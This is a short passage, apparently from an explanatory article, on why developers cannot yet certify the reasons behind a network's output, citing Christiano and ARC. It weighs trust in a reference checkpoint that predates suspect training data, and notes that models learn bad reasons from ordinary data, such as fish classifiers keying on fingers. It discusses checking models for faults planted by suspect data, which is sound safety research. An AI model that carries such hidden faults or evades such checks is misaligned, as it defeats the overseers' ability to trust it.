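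To certify the reasons behind an output, a developer would need an explanation complete enough to rule out the alternatives, and according to Christiano, ARC can't yet produce one for even the simplest networks. For now, trust in a reference has to rest partly on its history, such as whether the checkpoint predates the suspect data. Predating that data is useful evidence against faults the data would cause, but weaker evidence against faults in general, because models can also learn bad reasons from ordinary data. For example, image models trained on photographs of fish learned to look for fingers.
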